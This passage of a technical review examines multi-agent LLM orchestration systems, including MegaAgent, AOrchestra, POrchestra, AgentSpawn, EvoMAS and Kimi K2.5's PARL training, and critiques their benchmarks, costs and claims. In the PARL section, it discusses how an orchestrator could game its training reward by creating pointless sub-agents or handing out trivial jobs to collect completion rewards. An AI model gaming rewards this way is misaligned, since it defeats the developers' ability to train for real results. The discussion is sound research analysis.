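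The value of monitoring is less clear for the policies. Without it, 50 agents took 11 minutes to write policies that Wang and colleagues describe as mostly complete. The main fault they show is a list of ten unfinished points at the end of the policy on regulation, such as a missing timeline. The full system did better, but it used nearly twelve times as many agents and took more than four times as long. It is not obvious why monitoring raised the number of agents so much. Each check may have sent work back to the ministers, who then recruited more citizens to test the new draft.

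The 19-agent run is a poor basis for comparing a small team with a large one. Its ministers had to write everything alone, and the run ended after 450 seconds. The 19 agents also did not have the 8.8 million tokens that the 590 agents had.

### What did the crowd cost?

The full policy run used 8.85 million tokens, or about 15,000 per agent, and cost slightly more than half a cent per agent. Agents in the Gobang test used almost twelve times as many tokens, about 176,000 each. Only 381,000 of the policy run's tokens were output, or about 650 per agent. The typical agent therefore had a small job, producing roughly a page of text that included messages and checklists as well as policies.

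Recruitment used few tokens. The planning stage, which includes designing the team, took about 4% of the total in the Gobang test and less than 2% in the policy test. Nearly all the rest went into the work and the conversations around it. Agents read 17 tokens for each one they wrote in the Gobang test and 22 in the policy test. (The paper gives these ratios as 23 and 25, which don't match its own totals.) According to Wang and colleagues, most of the input comes from conversations between agents. They consider planning and communication the system's main bottleneck and suggest that agents should summarise or compress what they send each other.

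Wang and colleagues also report a speed of five seconds per agent, compared with 40 seconds for the fastest rival, and cite it as evidence that MegaAgent scales well. The figure comes from dividing 2,991 seconds by 590 agents, so it measures throughput, not how long each agent took to finish its job. The agents ran in parallel, and any one of them may have been active for several minutes.

Throughput per agent is also a misleading way to compare systems, because recruiting agents that do almost nothing improves it. Users care about when the policies are ready, and by that measure MegaAgent was the slowest of the five systems. It took 50 minutes, while CAMEL took 23 minutes and AutoGen took 40 seconds, but it was the only one to deliver full policies.

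### Does the cost of communication grow only logarithmically?

Wang and colleagues claim that the communication overhead between layers is O(log n) for n agents, meaning that each doubling of the team adds the same small amount. They contrast MegaAgent with systems whose agents work one after another, where the running time is O(n) and doubles when the team doubles.

The claim is easiest to test on a regular tree. Suppose every admin has b subordinates and there are d levels below the Boss Agent. The number of agents is then

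n = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

and d is roughly the logarithm of n to the base b. With b = 8 and d = 3, the tree has 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 agents, close to the size of the policy team. An instruction from the top reaches everyone in three steps. A fourth level brings the total to 4,681 agents and needs only one more step. In this sense the claim is correct, and it is a good reason to organise a large team as a tree.

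The hierarchy shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work, because every agent except the Boss Agent must still receive at least one message and run its model at least once. That makes at least 584 messages in the smaller tree and 4,680 in the larger one, so the number of messages and the bill grow in proportion to n.

Even the wait grows logarithmically only if the model's provider can run thousands of agents at once and b stays the same as the team grows, because an admin with more subordinates has more reports to read. MegaAgent doesn't fix b. Its policy team had only three levels, counting NationLeader, so an even tree would need about 24 subordinates per admin (1 + 24 + 576 = 601). If a larger team still had three levels, b would grow with the square root of n, so four times as many agents would mean about twice as many reports for each admin to read.

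The experiments hardly test the claim. Wang and colleagues support it by noting that MegaAgent took five seconds per agent and CAMEL about 700, but this compares two systems at one size each and doesn't show how one system's time changes as it grows. MegaAgent's running time did rise only 3.7-fold between the seven-agent Gobang test and the 590-agent policy test, close to the 3.3-fold rise expected from logarithmic growth. But the two tests used different tasks and models, so the match may well be a coincidence. A proper test would give the same task to teams of, say, 10, 50, 250 and 1,250 agents.

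### Were the policies any good?

To judge the policies, Wang and colleagues asked five language models whether each one was "reasonable as a national policy". On average, the models agreed on 27.4 of the 31 policies, disagreed on 1.2 and were neutral on 2.4. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the policies, agreed on 28. The highest count was 29, from both o1-mini and o1-preview, and the lowest was 25, from GPT-4o.

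Wang and colleagues also tested the judges on 50 real policies from American and British government websites and the World Health Organization, and on 50 other texts, half of them conversations and half meeting summaries. The judges classified 89% of the texts correctly, but recognizing a policy is much easier than telling a good policy from a bad one. They accepted about 87% of the real policies and about 88% of MegaAgent's. It is far more likely that the question is too easy to reveal a difference in quality than that GPT-4o-mini writes policy as well as these institutions do.

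The judges did at least reject thin material. They accepted none of AutoGen's five policies, an average of three of CAMEL's twelve, and about two of AgentVerse's thirteen. These verdicts support the claim that MegaAgent produced more complete output than the other systems.

The printed example is less impressive. The final health policy requires assessments for building projects above "a specified budget threshold (to be defined)", and a later section calls for someone to define the threshold. Other sections recommend that the reader suggest safety metrics or identify community health programmes that the government could promote. These passages sound like the citizens' comments, copied into the policy without anyone acting on them. The 50-agent run without monitoring produced a document that looks at least as much like a health policy, with promises of universal health care and a national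 programme to reduce medical errors.

The judges' question also doesn't cover whether the policies fit together, which is the main reason to have ministers talk to each other. A health policy and a budget can each be reasonable even if the budget contains no money for the health policy. Wang and colleagues did not report checking for such contradictions.

Neither of the two main tests includes a comparison with one model working alone on a similar prompt and budget. The closest is AutoGen's run on the policy task, which used one agent with a one-line prompt and took 40 seconds. A cheap way to add this comparison would be to ask GPT-4o-mini for the same 31 policies one at a time, with the detailed instructions that the ministers received, and show the results to the same five judges.

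## How are agents created while a task is already running?

MegaAgent's agents could recruit others at any point in a task, but their prompts strongly encouraged them to appoint a large team early. Several systems from 2026 instead start with one agent that creates sub-agents when they are needed.

One reason to create agents during a task is that the right division of labour is often unknown at the start. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a guest about a reservation and to book a cab only if the guest confirms within three minutes. The assistant can't know in advance whether it will need to book a cab. GAIA2, a benchmark with simulated email, calendar and shopping apps, contains tasks like this. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAgents on 32 GAIA2 scenarios in which the requirements change during the task. AutoAgents completed none of them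 with any of three models, while a single ReAct agent completed 22% to 38%. Feng and colleagues froze AutoAgents' plan for this comparison, although the original system can add steps, so the result is mostly evidence against fixing the whole plan in advance.

The other reason is that a long task fills the context window. Sub-agents can do the reading and report only what matters. Models also tend to do worse as their context grows, even before the window is full, which researchers call context rot.

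*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) still decides whether to split a request before any work starts. It scores each request from 0 to 10 and splits only those above a threshold. The score depends on the request's length, the number of requirements, the fields and tools it involves, and words such as "list" (simple) or "design" (very complex). This scoring takes little compute, but it can underrate a short question that requires a lot of work.

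### An agent as four choices

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, define an agent as four things, Φ = (I, C, T, M):

- I is the instruction, which states the goal and what counts as success.
- C is the context, meaning the earlier findings that the agent needs.
- T is the set of tools it may use.
- M is the underlying model.

AutoAgents also defined each agent by four things, but these mostly described its role, and every agent ran on GPT-4. AOrchestra replaces the persona with a specific job and lets the model vary between agents.

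The orchestrator has only two actions. Delegate(Φ) creates a sub-agent from the four parts and waits for its report. Finish(y) ends the task with the answer y. The orchestrator can't search the web or run code, so its context contains little more than the task and the reports. The orchestrator can take up to ten actions, and each sub-agent can take up to 50 steps. When a sub-agent stops, a separate model call condenses the record of its work into five to ten bullet points.

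AOrchestra runs one sub-agent at a time, so it gains no speed from parallel work, but the orchestrator can use each sub-agent's report to decide what the next one should do.

### Nine sub-agents and a jade snake

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One question asks how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in the Metropolitan Museum's 2015 exhibition, which was named after that year's zodiac animal, have a visible hand. AOrchestra found the correct answer, 11, after using nine sub-agents and spending $3.06.

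Ruan and colleagues print the orchestrator's decisions but not the sub-agents' replies, so the replies have to be inferred from the next brief.

1. The first brief asks for the exhibition, the set of figures and a count from the museum's images. It also suggests a range of catalogue numbers, which the orchestrator has guessed. They turn out to belong to unrelated drawings.
2. The second brief warns against those numbers and suggests the right ones, 02.18.730a to l. The second, third and fourth sub-agents identify the jade figures but produce no usable count.
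3. The fifth sub-agent runs out of time. Its record does include a useful remark, that the snake's hands are hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator passes this on to the sixth.
4. Before the seventh brief, the orchestrator refers to a description in which every figure except the snake holds an object. It infers that the answer is probably 11 and uses three more sub-agents to check.
5. The orchestrator submits 11. Its reasoning is that a figure holding an object must have a visible hand.

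Ruan and colleagues present this run as an example of recovery from errors. That is fair, since the remark about the snake was preserved even though the sub-agent that found it never finished. But the briefs also show how information gets lost as it is passed down to sub-agents.

The orchestrator had just quoted to itself a description that settles which figures have hidden hands, but it left the description out of the seventh brief and wrote only that images and descriptions "suggest" the other eleven hold objects. In the eighth and ninth briefs, it then asked for a museum description that settles the same question. A better brief would have included the quoted sentence and asked the sub-agent to find its source.

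The definition of a hand also changes between briefs. The first excludes animal paws, the fifth includes paws that act as hands, and the seventh excludes paws again, so two sub-agents could have examined the same figures correctly and returned different numbers.

All nine briefs name the same model, and none specifies a set of tools. Only two of the definition's four parts, the instruction and the context, changed from one sub-agent to the next.

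### How well does AOrchestra work?

Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and on 100 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, where agents must fix real bugs in software projects. Feng and colleagues later repeated both tests while developing a rival system, POrchestra. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with Gemini-3-Flash, a fast Google model. ReAct and Mini-SWE are single agents.

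| System | GAIA, Ruan and colleagues | GAIA, Feng and colleagues | SWE-Bench, Ruan and colleagues | SWE-Bench, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 49.1 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 53.0 |
| Mini-SWE | 58.2 | 75.2 | 56.0 | 75.0 |
| AOrchestra | 80.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 76.0 |
| POrchestra | – | 78.2 | – | 77.0 |

AOrchestra's own scores are fairly similar in both sets of tests, but its lead differs, mainly because one team got better results from the single agents than the other did. In the repeat, AOrchestra beat Mini-SWE by two questions on GAIA and by one problem on SWE-Bench. Feng and colleagues' figures are probably the better guide to AOrchestra's advantage, because they were also comparing their own system with the single agents and had no obvious reason to make those agents look good.

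The original paper also overstates its results in places. Ruan and colleagues give the overall gain as 16.28%, once as a relative improvement and once in percentage points, but their scores imply an average lead of 16.8 points over the best competitor on each benchmark. They also claim that AOrchestra consistently outperforms the others, but when DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out the tasks, Mini-SWE solved 84% of the SWE-Bench problems and AOrchestra 76%. AOrchestra had extra help, because its orchestrator still ran on Gemini-3-Flash.

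On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, AOrchestra completed 52.9% of 70 tasks, compared with 34.3% for the best competitor. The orchestrator hardly divided the work among its sub-agents. Each sub-agent started in a fresh environment without any earlier work, so the orchestrator was instructed to list which steps to repeat and which to avoid. In effect, AOrchestra had several tries at the whole task, with notes from the previous ones. Single agents came close when they also had several tries. Mini-SWE solved 50.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs and OpenHands solved 51.4%, though a user would still need a way to tell which run had succeeded.

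AOrchestra is also expensive. With Gemini-3-Flash throughout, it cost $0.79 per GAIA question on average, about eleven times ReAct's $0.07. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the sub-agents cut the cost to $0.14 but lowered the score to 67.9%.

Letting the orchestrator choose among several models did not improve accuracy: it scored 72.1% at $0.70 per question. Another model then rewrote the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds, based on past results and costs, which raised the score to 75.2% and cut the cost to $0.57. This is cheaper than using Gemini-3-Flash for everything but still less accurate, so choosing among models has so far mainly saved money.

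### How much should a sub-agent know?

Ruan and colleagues compared three ways to brief a sub-agent on 50 GAIA questions. The sub-agent received no context, the orchestrator's entire context, or a selection written by the orchestrator. They report average scores of 86%, 84% and 96%, but their scores for each difficulty level imply averages of 84%, 84% and 92%.

On the corrected figures, the system solved 46 questions when sub-agents received selected context, and 42 when they received either all of it or none. A difference of four questions is weak evidence that selection helps. The sub-agents "without context" could also still see the user's original question, because it was part of their standard prompt. The result does suggest that passing on everything is no better than passing on nothing, which is plausible if irrelevant text distracts the model.

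Choosing what context to give a new sub-agent is hard. In a GAIA2 run from Feng and colleagues, for example, the task was to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate and save every loft there. The orchestrator already had the rates for 18 postal codes and created a sub-agent to look up the other 12 and compare all 30. It mentioned in the brief that rates for "many zip codes" were already known but didn't include them, so the sub-agent couldn't make the comparison. The lowest rate the sub-agent found was 12.17, while the lowest overall was 3.44, which was among the 18 it hadn't been given.

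This is a common way for a summary to fail. "Many rates are known" accurately describes the progress, but the next agent needed the numbers. A brief for a comparison should contain the values or the name of the file they are in.

The opposite mistake is to pass on too many guesses. In another run, an orchestrator told a sub-agent that the target website was "likely" academic-writing.org. The sub-agent searched that site and found a human essay-writing service. The catalogue numbers in the zodiac run caused similar trouble. A sub-agent can't see where a claim in its brief came from, so the orchestrator should separate earlier agents' findings from its own guesses.

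### A sub-agent that can ask

The crime-rate run succeeded because POrchestra lets a sub-agent pause and ask for a better brief. The sub-agent asked for the missing rates, the orchestrator sent all 30, and the same sub-agent finished the job. In AOrchestra, the sub-agent could only have stopped or guessed, and a replacement would have started without its memory.

POrchestra's sub-agents can submit a result, stop, or request a revision. A request contains three things:

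- the status, meaning what the sub-agent has done and where it is stuck
- the change it wants, to its goal, context, tools or remaining number of steps
- the evidence, such as the tool results that show the problem

The orchestrator then revises the brief or ends the sub-agent's work. If it revises the brief, the sub-agent continues with its full history plus a note of what changed.

Feng and colleagues support the design with a simple calculation. Suppose a sub-agent runs for H steps, a problem appears at a random point, and nobody can change the brief until the end. The average wait for help is H/2 steps, and the chance of getting it within δ steps is δ/H. With H = 30, their default limit on GAIA2, the average wait is 15 steps and the chance of help within three steps is 10%. The calculation assumes a stuck sub-agent uses up all its steps. AOrchestra's sub-agents can stop early and report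 that they are blocked, so their average wait is probably shorter.

A sub-agent that can ask for help may still be slow to do so. One GAIA question required Greenland's estimated population for 2020, as Wikipedia gave it on January 1, 2021. The sub-agent had tools for searching the web and reading pages, but they returned only newer figures. It tried for 26 steps before asking for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code, an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history, and 15 more steps. The sub-agent's next action returned the figure, 56,081.

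In a separate test, Feng and colleagues removed tools at random during GAIA2 tasks. Sub-agents recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. The contrast with Greenland makes sense, because an agent can easily recognise that a tool has disappeared, while poor search results don't rule out that the next search will work.

POrchestra's gains were largest on GAIA2, where new events arrive during the task. It completed 47.7% to 55.5% of the 128 scenarios, depending on the model, and beat the best competitor by 7 to 11 percentage points. On SWE-Bench, it led by one problem out of 100 with each of the three models. This fits the theory, since a faulty program doesn't change while an agent is repairing it.

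Feng and colleagues also switched off one kind of revision at a time on GAIA2. Success fell by 10.2 points when the orchestrator couldn't change the goal, 7.8 without changes to context, 7.1 without changes to tools, and 6.3 without extra steps. The requests cost money but saved more than they cost. With sub-agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2, a GAIA2 task cost about $0.10, compared with $0.17 for AOrchestra.

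### Could a formula decide when to spawn?

AOrchestra and POrchestra leave the decision to create a sub-agent to a model. Costa (2026), in *AgentSpawn*, proposes a formula for programming tasks. The program measures five things while an agent works, scales each to between 0 and 1, and adds them up:

S = 0.30·F + 0.20·C + 0.25·T + 0.15·W + 0.10·U

F is the number of files that have to change together, C is the complexity of the code, T is the number of tests that fail after a change, W is the share of the context window in use, and U is the agent's uncertainty about its next action. If S exceeds 0.7, the program creates a sub-agent. The highest of the five measures determines its type, such as a testing specialist when T is highest. The five specialist types are defined in advance, and only the timing of their creation is decided during the task.

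With these weights, a completely full context window adds only 0.15 to the score, so it can't trigger a sub-agent unless the other measures are high too. This is odd, because a full context window is one of the main reasons to create a sub-agent.

AgentSpawn also uses a formula to choose the context. It scores each item in the parent's memory on shared keywords (weight 0.3), links in the code (0.3), recency (0.2) and similarity of meaning (0.2), and the sub-agent receives every item that scores above 0.5. Unlike a written summary, this keeps exact values intact. But an old item that shares no keywords with the new task can score at most 0.5, so AgentSpawn would leave it out no matter how relevant it was.

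Up to four sub-agents may work at once, and their edits can conflict. If two of them change different lines of a file, the program keeps both changes. If they change the same lines, a language model tries to reconcile the two versions, and the parent agent decides if that fails. As in MegaAgent, edits to different lines can still contradict each other unnoticed.

Costa's AgentSpawn paper contains tables of results and claims 34% higher completion rates than fixed teams, but it lists building the prototype and testing it on SWE-bench with proper baselines as future work. AgentSpawn is therefore still a design, and the figures can't be treated as measurements.

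### Can sub-agents create their own sub-agents?

In principle, a sub-agent can divide its part of the task again, as MegaAgent's recruits could. Several other systems developed this idea before 2026. According to Srivastava and colleagues, TDAG split tasks dynamically and generated agents for them. They also mention ADaPT, which splits a task only as needed. ReDel (2024) was a toolkit for building recursive teams of agents. THREAD (2025) let a model recursively spawn sub-agents to solve smaller parts of a problem.

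Recursion needs a limit because the number of agents multiplies at each level. Costa allows three levels, counting the first agent, and four sub-agents at once. If the limit of four applies to each parent, up to 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 agents can be active. Two more levels would raise the maximum to 341.

AOrchestra avoids the problem by letting only the orchestrator use the Delegate action. A sub-agent has tools for searching or running code but none for creating agents, so there is never more than one level below the orchestrator. POrchestra does the same, although a sub-agent can ask the orchestrator to split its task.

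Because of this restriction, a sub-agent with an unexpectedly large job has to return it to the orchestrator, whose context then fills with details of how to divide it. This probably matters little for jobs that fit into ten delegations.

### From research systems to products

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can give part of a job to a sub-agent with its own context window, prompt and tool permissions. Ruan and colleagues, who tested Claude Code as a competing system, describe these sub-agents as specialists that people usually configure by hand. The model can therefore delegate work during a task, but typically to sub-agents that someone defined earlier.

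OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own machines and control by chat. With OpenClaw's *Swarm*, a model writes a short JavaScript program that launches sub-agents. The main command, `agents.run`, takes a prompt and returns the sub-agent's answer. The program can use a loop to create one agent for each item on a list, or an `if` statement to create another agent only when a result calls for it.

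One example in the documentation reviews a piece of software:

1. The program launches three sub-agents at once, to examine authentication, storage and recovery.
2. Each returns a finding, its evidence and a level of confidence, in a format that the program checks.
3. The program waits for all three and keeps the successful reports even if one agent fails.
4. A fourth sub-agent receives the reports and the list of failures, reconciles them and explains any disagreements.

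The program passes the reports to the fourth agent in full, so no orchestrator has to copy or paraphrase them, and information can't be lost at this step as the crime rates were. But the program can react only in ways the model thought of when writing it. If the three reports show that the real problem is elsewhere, the model has to write another program, whereas AOrchestra's orchestrator reconsiders the plan after every report.

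The model can write the program without knowing how many agents it will need. For example, one sub-agent can divide the job into independent tasks, and the program then launches an agent for each. OpenClaw recommends this over letting sub-agents create their own, because its limits and monitoring tools are designed for a single level of sub-agents. Users can configure it to enforce a single level and to cap the number of agents.

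Each sub-agent in a swarm runs only once and accepts no further instructions, so the program has to start a new one, with whatever context it needs, to continue the work. Sub-agents in a swarm also can't ask a person for permission, so OpenClaw refuses any action that would require it, and the sub-agent can only report the refusal. The documentation recommends swarms for about five or more similar jobs, and ordinary sub-agents, which accept follow-up messages, for fewer.

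The sub-agent returns its complete final answer to the parent, up to 100 KB. OpenClaw cuts off longer answers and marks the result as incomplete. For long reports, OpenClaw's recommended approach is to have the sub-agent write to a file and return the file's location. This also means the parent doesn't have to read text it may not need.

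## Can a model learn when to create agents, and which?

AOrchestra and OpenClaw rely on general-purpose models that follow a prompt, so whoever writes the prompt has to know when delegation helps and what a good brief contains. Researchers have tried three ways to improve on this. In search, a meta-agent proposes team designs, tests them and keeps the best. In supervised training, a model learns from examples of good teams. In reinforcement learning, a model designs teams and receives a reward based on how well they perform.

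### Searching for a better team

Research on searching for agent system designs usually starts from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune. A meta-agent writes a whole system as code, the system attempts some test tasks, and the meta-agent uses the results to write the next version. The paper argues that designs found this way will eventually surpass hand-built ones. Code can express almost any arrangement of agents, but generated code often fails to run.

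A different group, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, had the meta-agent edit a configuration file instead. The file lists each agent's model, prompt and tools, and specifies which agents pass their output to which others. A fixed program reads the file and runs the team. For each task, the search goes as follows:

1. The meta-agent picks a few designs from a pool and adapts them to the task.
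2. Each team attempts the task. An LLM judge scores the result, and the program subtracts a penalty for tokens and time.
3. The meta-agent reads the records and writes a new design. It either changes one kind of component in one design, such as the prompts, or combines agents from two designs.
4. The new team attempts the task and gets a score. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.
5. The best design joins the pool, and a summary of what helped goes into a memory for later tasks.

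EvoMAS did slightly better with three rounds of changes than with five, but the starting pool mattered more. This pool contained hand-built teams from earlier papers, including MetaGPT for programming tasks. On a small set of hard reasoning problems, EvoMAS scored 49.1% with this pool and 33.5% with an empty one. Across six other starting pools, the search improved on the pool's existing performance by 1.2 to 7.6 points. Pools generated by agents came within 1.7 points of the hand-picked ones, so people don't have to write the starting designs.

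EvoMAS runs several teams on every task, so its higher scores could come simply from having more attempts. Hu and colleagues tested this on SWE-Bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single agent solved 33.6% of the problems, and letting it continue until it had used 29 million tokens didn't help. Choosing the best of ten attempts raised the score to 37.8% but used 40 million tokens. EvoMAS scored 42.7% with 29 million tokens. This is fairly good evidence that the search improved results beyond what repeated attempts could achieve.

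Some other claims are weaker. EvoMAS reached 63.8% on the same benchmark when it could choose among three models for each agent. The paper states that even its weakest meta-agent beat every other method, and gives 50.2% as the best competing score. But its main table lists a score of 56.4% for a single agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, one of the three models available to EvoMAS. EvoMAS scored no higher than this single agent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the meta-agent.

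The choice of models also explains much of EvoMAS's 10.5-point lead over EvoAgent, an earlier evolutionary method, on the full set of reasoning problems. When both used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EvoAgent scored 48.2% and EvoMAS 44.5%. EvoMAS scored higher with each of the other two models.

Search is expensive while the pool is still growing. According to Hu and colleagues, the pool settles after 300 to 400 tasks, and from then on the system can pick a design and run it once. Other researchers have questioned whether searches like this ever save more than they cost.

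### Learning to write a team from examples

MAS-GPT (Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated trials by training a model on selected examples of multi-agent code. Given a task, the model writes the whole team as a program in one go.

MAS-GPT did badly when Hu and colleagues tested it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet running the agents, it solved 3.1% of SWE-Bench Verified, less than a tenth of the single agent's score. On the smaller SWE-Bench Lite, only 1.2% of the programs it generated ran, compared with 71.5% on the reasoning problems. ADAS did better but still scored below a single agent in ten of twelve combinations of benchmark and model. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and MAS-GPT's training examples may have included little that resembled repairing a large software project. Failing on unfamiliar tasks is a general risk of supervised training, because the model learns to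 imitate the teams in its examples and gets no feedback on how its own teams perform.

### Who deserves the credit?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training program adjusts it to make choices that led to high rewards more likely. This is simple enough when one agent solves a maths problem. But when a team fails, the cause may be the way the orchestrator divided the work, the instructions it wrote, or a mistake by a sub-agent. Researchers call the problem of working out which was responsible credit assignment.

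In the crime-rate search, for example, the sub-agent couldn't find the right answer because its brief left out most of the rates. If training rewards only a correct final answer, it would discourage the sub-agent's sensible search along with the bad brief. It would also encourage the orchestrator to write more poor briefs if a sub-agent succeeded despite one.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 84 works on training teams and related topics. Of these, 23 assign feedback to individual agents, eight to the orchestrator's decisions, and two to single messages. Only one of the last two estimates how the result would have changed if a message had been different. None of the 84 used reinforcement learning specifically to teach an orchestrator when to stop. Zhang selected the works by hand, so the counts may not represent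 the field.

### How did Kimi K2.5 learn to create sub-agents?

The clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Kimi K2.5, a model Moonshot released in early 2026. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL).

PARL trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed copies of the model from an earlier point in training. The training program treats their reports like search results, as text the orchestrator reads but did not write. This removes part of the credit problem, since only the orchestrator's choices can be rewarded. A sub-agent's mistake still lowers the orchestrator's reward, but the sub-agents' abilities stay the same long enough for the orchestrator to learn what they can do. To save computing power, the Kimi Team started with small sub-agents and then moved to larger ones.

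The reward for a solution y to a task x has three terms:

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

- r_perf measures how good the final result is.
- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.
- r_finish rewards it for sub-tasks that sub-agents complete.

The second term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. It guards against what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work as a single agent. An untrained orchestrator probably delegates badly, so delegation lowers its score at first, and it may stop delegating before it has trained enough to do it well. But rewarding the creation of sub-agents can also lead to spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The r_finish term makes this less rewarding, because sub-agents with pointless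 or impossible jobs don't complete them.

An orchestrator could presumably still collect r_finish by handing out trivial jobs. The Kimi Team therefore reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result.

The training tasks also favoured delegation. They included searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and downloads of many files, all hard for one agent to finish within the step limit. The prompts included no instruction to work in parallel. Accuracy and the number of sub-agents working at once both rose during training. However, a model trained mostly on tasks that favour delegation may not learn much about when one agent is enough.

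### Counting only the slowest sub-agent

PARL limits how long a task may take by counting critical steps. The count treats a task as a series of stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes some steps of its own, usually one, and may start a group of sub-agents. Only the sub-agent that takes the most steps counts:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

Suppose a user wants facts about ten companies, and each company takes six steps to research. An agent working alone needs 60 steps for the research and one to write the answer. An orchestrator can create ten sub-agents in one step, wait six steps for them, and write the answer in one more, for a total of 8 critical steps. The table shows how the count changes with other arrangements.

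| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 61 | 61 |
| Ten sub-agents with one company each | 8 | 62 |
| Two sub-agents, with nine companies and one | 56 | 62 |
| Ten sub-agents, one of which needs 30 steps | 32 | 86 |
| Ten useful sub-agents and ten that each take one pointless step | 8 | 72 |

An uneven split saves almost nothing because the whole group has to wait for its slowest sub-agent. The measure therefore rewards balanced divisions of work, but it doesn't penalise waste. The ten pointless sub-agents in the last row add no critical steps, although the user has to pay for them.

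### Is the trained swarm faster and more accurate?

On wide searches, which involve collecting many items from many sources, the Kimi Team reports an F1 score of 79.0% for the swarm and 72.8% for a single agent. F1 combines the share of collected items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. The swarm was also up to 4.5 times as fast. The team also reports that the time saved grew as the required score rose, and that running time fell by 80% in internal tests.

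Kimi's maker produced all of these figures, and part of the gain in accuracy may come from the test conditions. In the wide-search tests, it counted a task as failed if the text overflowed the context window, and did not try to shorten the text first. This rule probably hurt the single agent more, since it had only one window. The single agent might have come closer to the swarm's accuracy by discarding old search results. The orchestrator and sub-agents could also take up to 100 steps each, so the swarm had a far larger total allowance than any one of its agents.

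The sizes are also the maker's own claims. Kimi gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and about 1,500 tool calls for K2.5, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. Zhang lists these numbers as publicly reported, not independently verified. At full size, each sub-agent would average about 15 tool calls in K2.5 and 13 steps in K2.6, which is quite a small job.

In one of Kimi's examples, the task is to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, and the orchestrator creates 100 sub-agents to search for them. This division is sensible, but it is nearly explicit in the request, so the example is weak evidence of whether the model can find a good division when the task doesn't make one obvious.

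### Training the designer and the workers together

Fixed sub-agents also limit what an orchestrator can achieve, because no division of work helps if the sub-agents can't do their parts. *MetaAgent-X* (May 2026) presents a method that trains both a designer and an executor. The designer writes a short Python program that defines a team, using ready-made templates and tools, and the executor plays all the agents in it. In the main experiments, both roles use the same small model, Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, with different prompts.

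Training begins with supervised examples, 3,000 for the designer and 8,000 for the executor. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced them, and the developers kept only those that led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning follows:

1. For each problem, the designer writes four teams.
2. The executor runs each team four times, which gives 16 results.
3. The designer's reward for a team is the average of its four results, compared with the averages of the other teams.
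4. The executor's reward for a run is its result compared with the average of all 16.

Suppose team A solves the problem in three of its four runs and team B in only one. The designer learns to prefer A. With only one run per team, luck could have reversed the order. The executor's feedback is less precise. If a run fails because the team was badly designed, the executor still gets a low reward, and so does every agent in the run, including any that did its job well.

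The designer and the executor take turns training, 30 steps at a time. When the developers trained both at once, performance improved and then collapsed, and the model often repeated meaningless text until it reached the length limit.

The table shows results for the larger model on three programming and three mathematics benchmarks. The supernet is the system by Zhang, Niu and colleagues that chooses an arrangement of agents for each question.

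| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent with reinforcement learning | Supernet | MetaAgent-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 22.8% | 25.7% | 24.3% | 41.0% |
| APPS | 30.2% | 37.0% | 30.0% | 38.0% |
| CodeContests | 15.8% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 17.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 45.8% | 40.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.9% | 26.7% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 55.0% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 61.0% |
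| Average | 27.2% | 29.1% | 32.2% | 38.3% |

MetaAgent-X scored 21.7 percentage points higher than an untrained single agent on AIME 2024, but the supernet did better than both. The paper's headline claim, that MetaAgent-X beats existing automatic systems by up to 21.7%, is based on that lead over the single agent.

The single agent with reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison. MetaAgent-X beat it by an average of 9.2 points with the larger model and 5.2 with the smaller one. But the single agent doesn't seem to have been trained on the DeepSeek examples, which alone raised MetaAgent-X's average to 32.2%. The comparison lacks a single agent that learns from DeepSeek's solutions before reinforcement learning.

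Training only the designer hardly helped. After the supervised stage, the model averaged 37.3% on mathematics and 27.0% on programming. From there, training the designer alone raised the averages to 38.6% and 27.5%, training the executor alone to 39.6% and 30.7%, and training both in turn to 44.8% and 32.0%. On these benchmarks, a better designer helped mainly when combined with a better executor. This may not apply to PARL, which trains a much larger model on tasks where parallel work saves time.

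MetaAgent-X also learned to vary the size of its teams. It used one agent for 55% of the APPS problems but for only 19% of the harder AIME 2024 problems. In most other cases it paired an agent that solved the problem with one that criticised the solution. It used larger groups, working in parallel under a judge, for at most about 11% of the problems on any benchmark.

### A swarm without an orchestrator

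All the systems described so far have a central designer or orchestrator. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) replaces it with an auction. Before each turn, every agent submits a bid between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acts.

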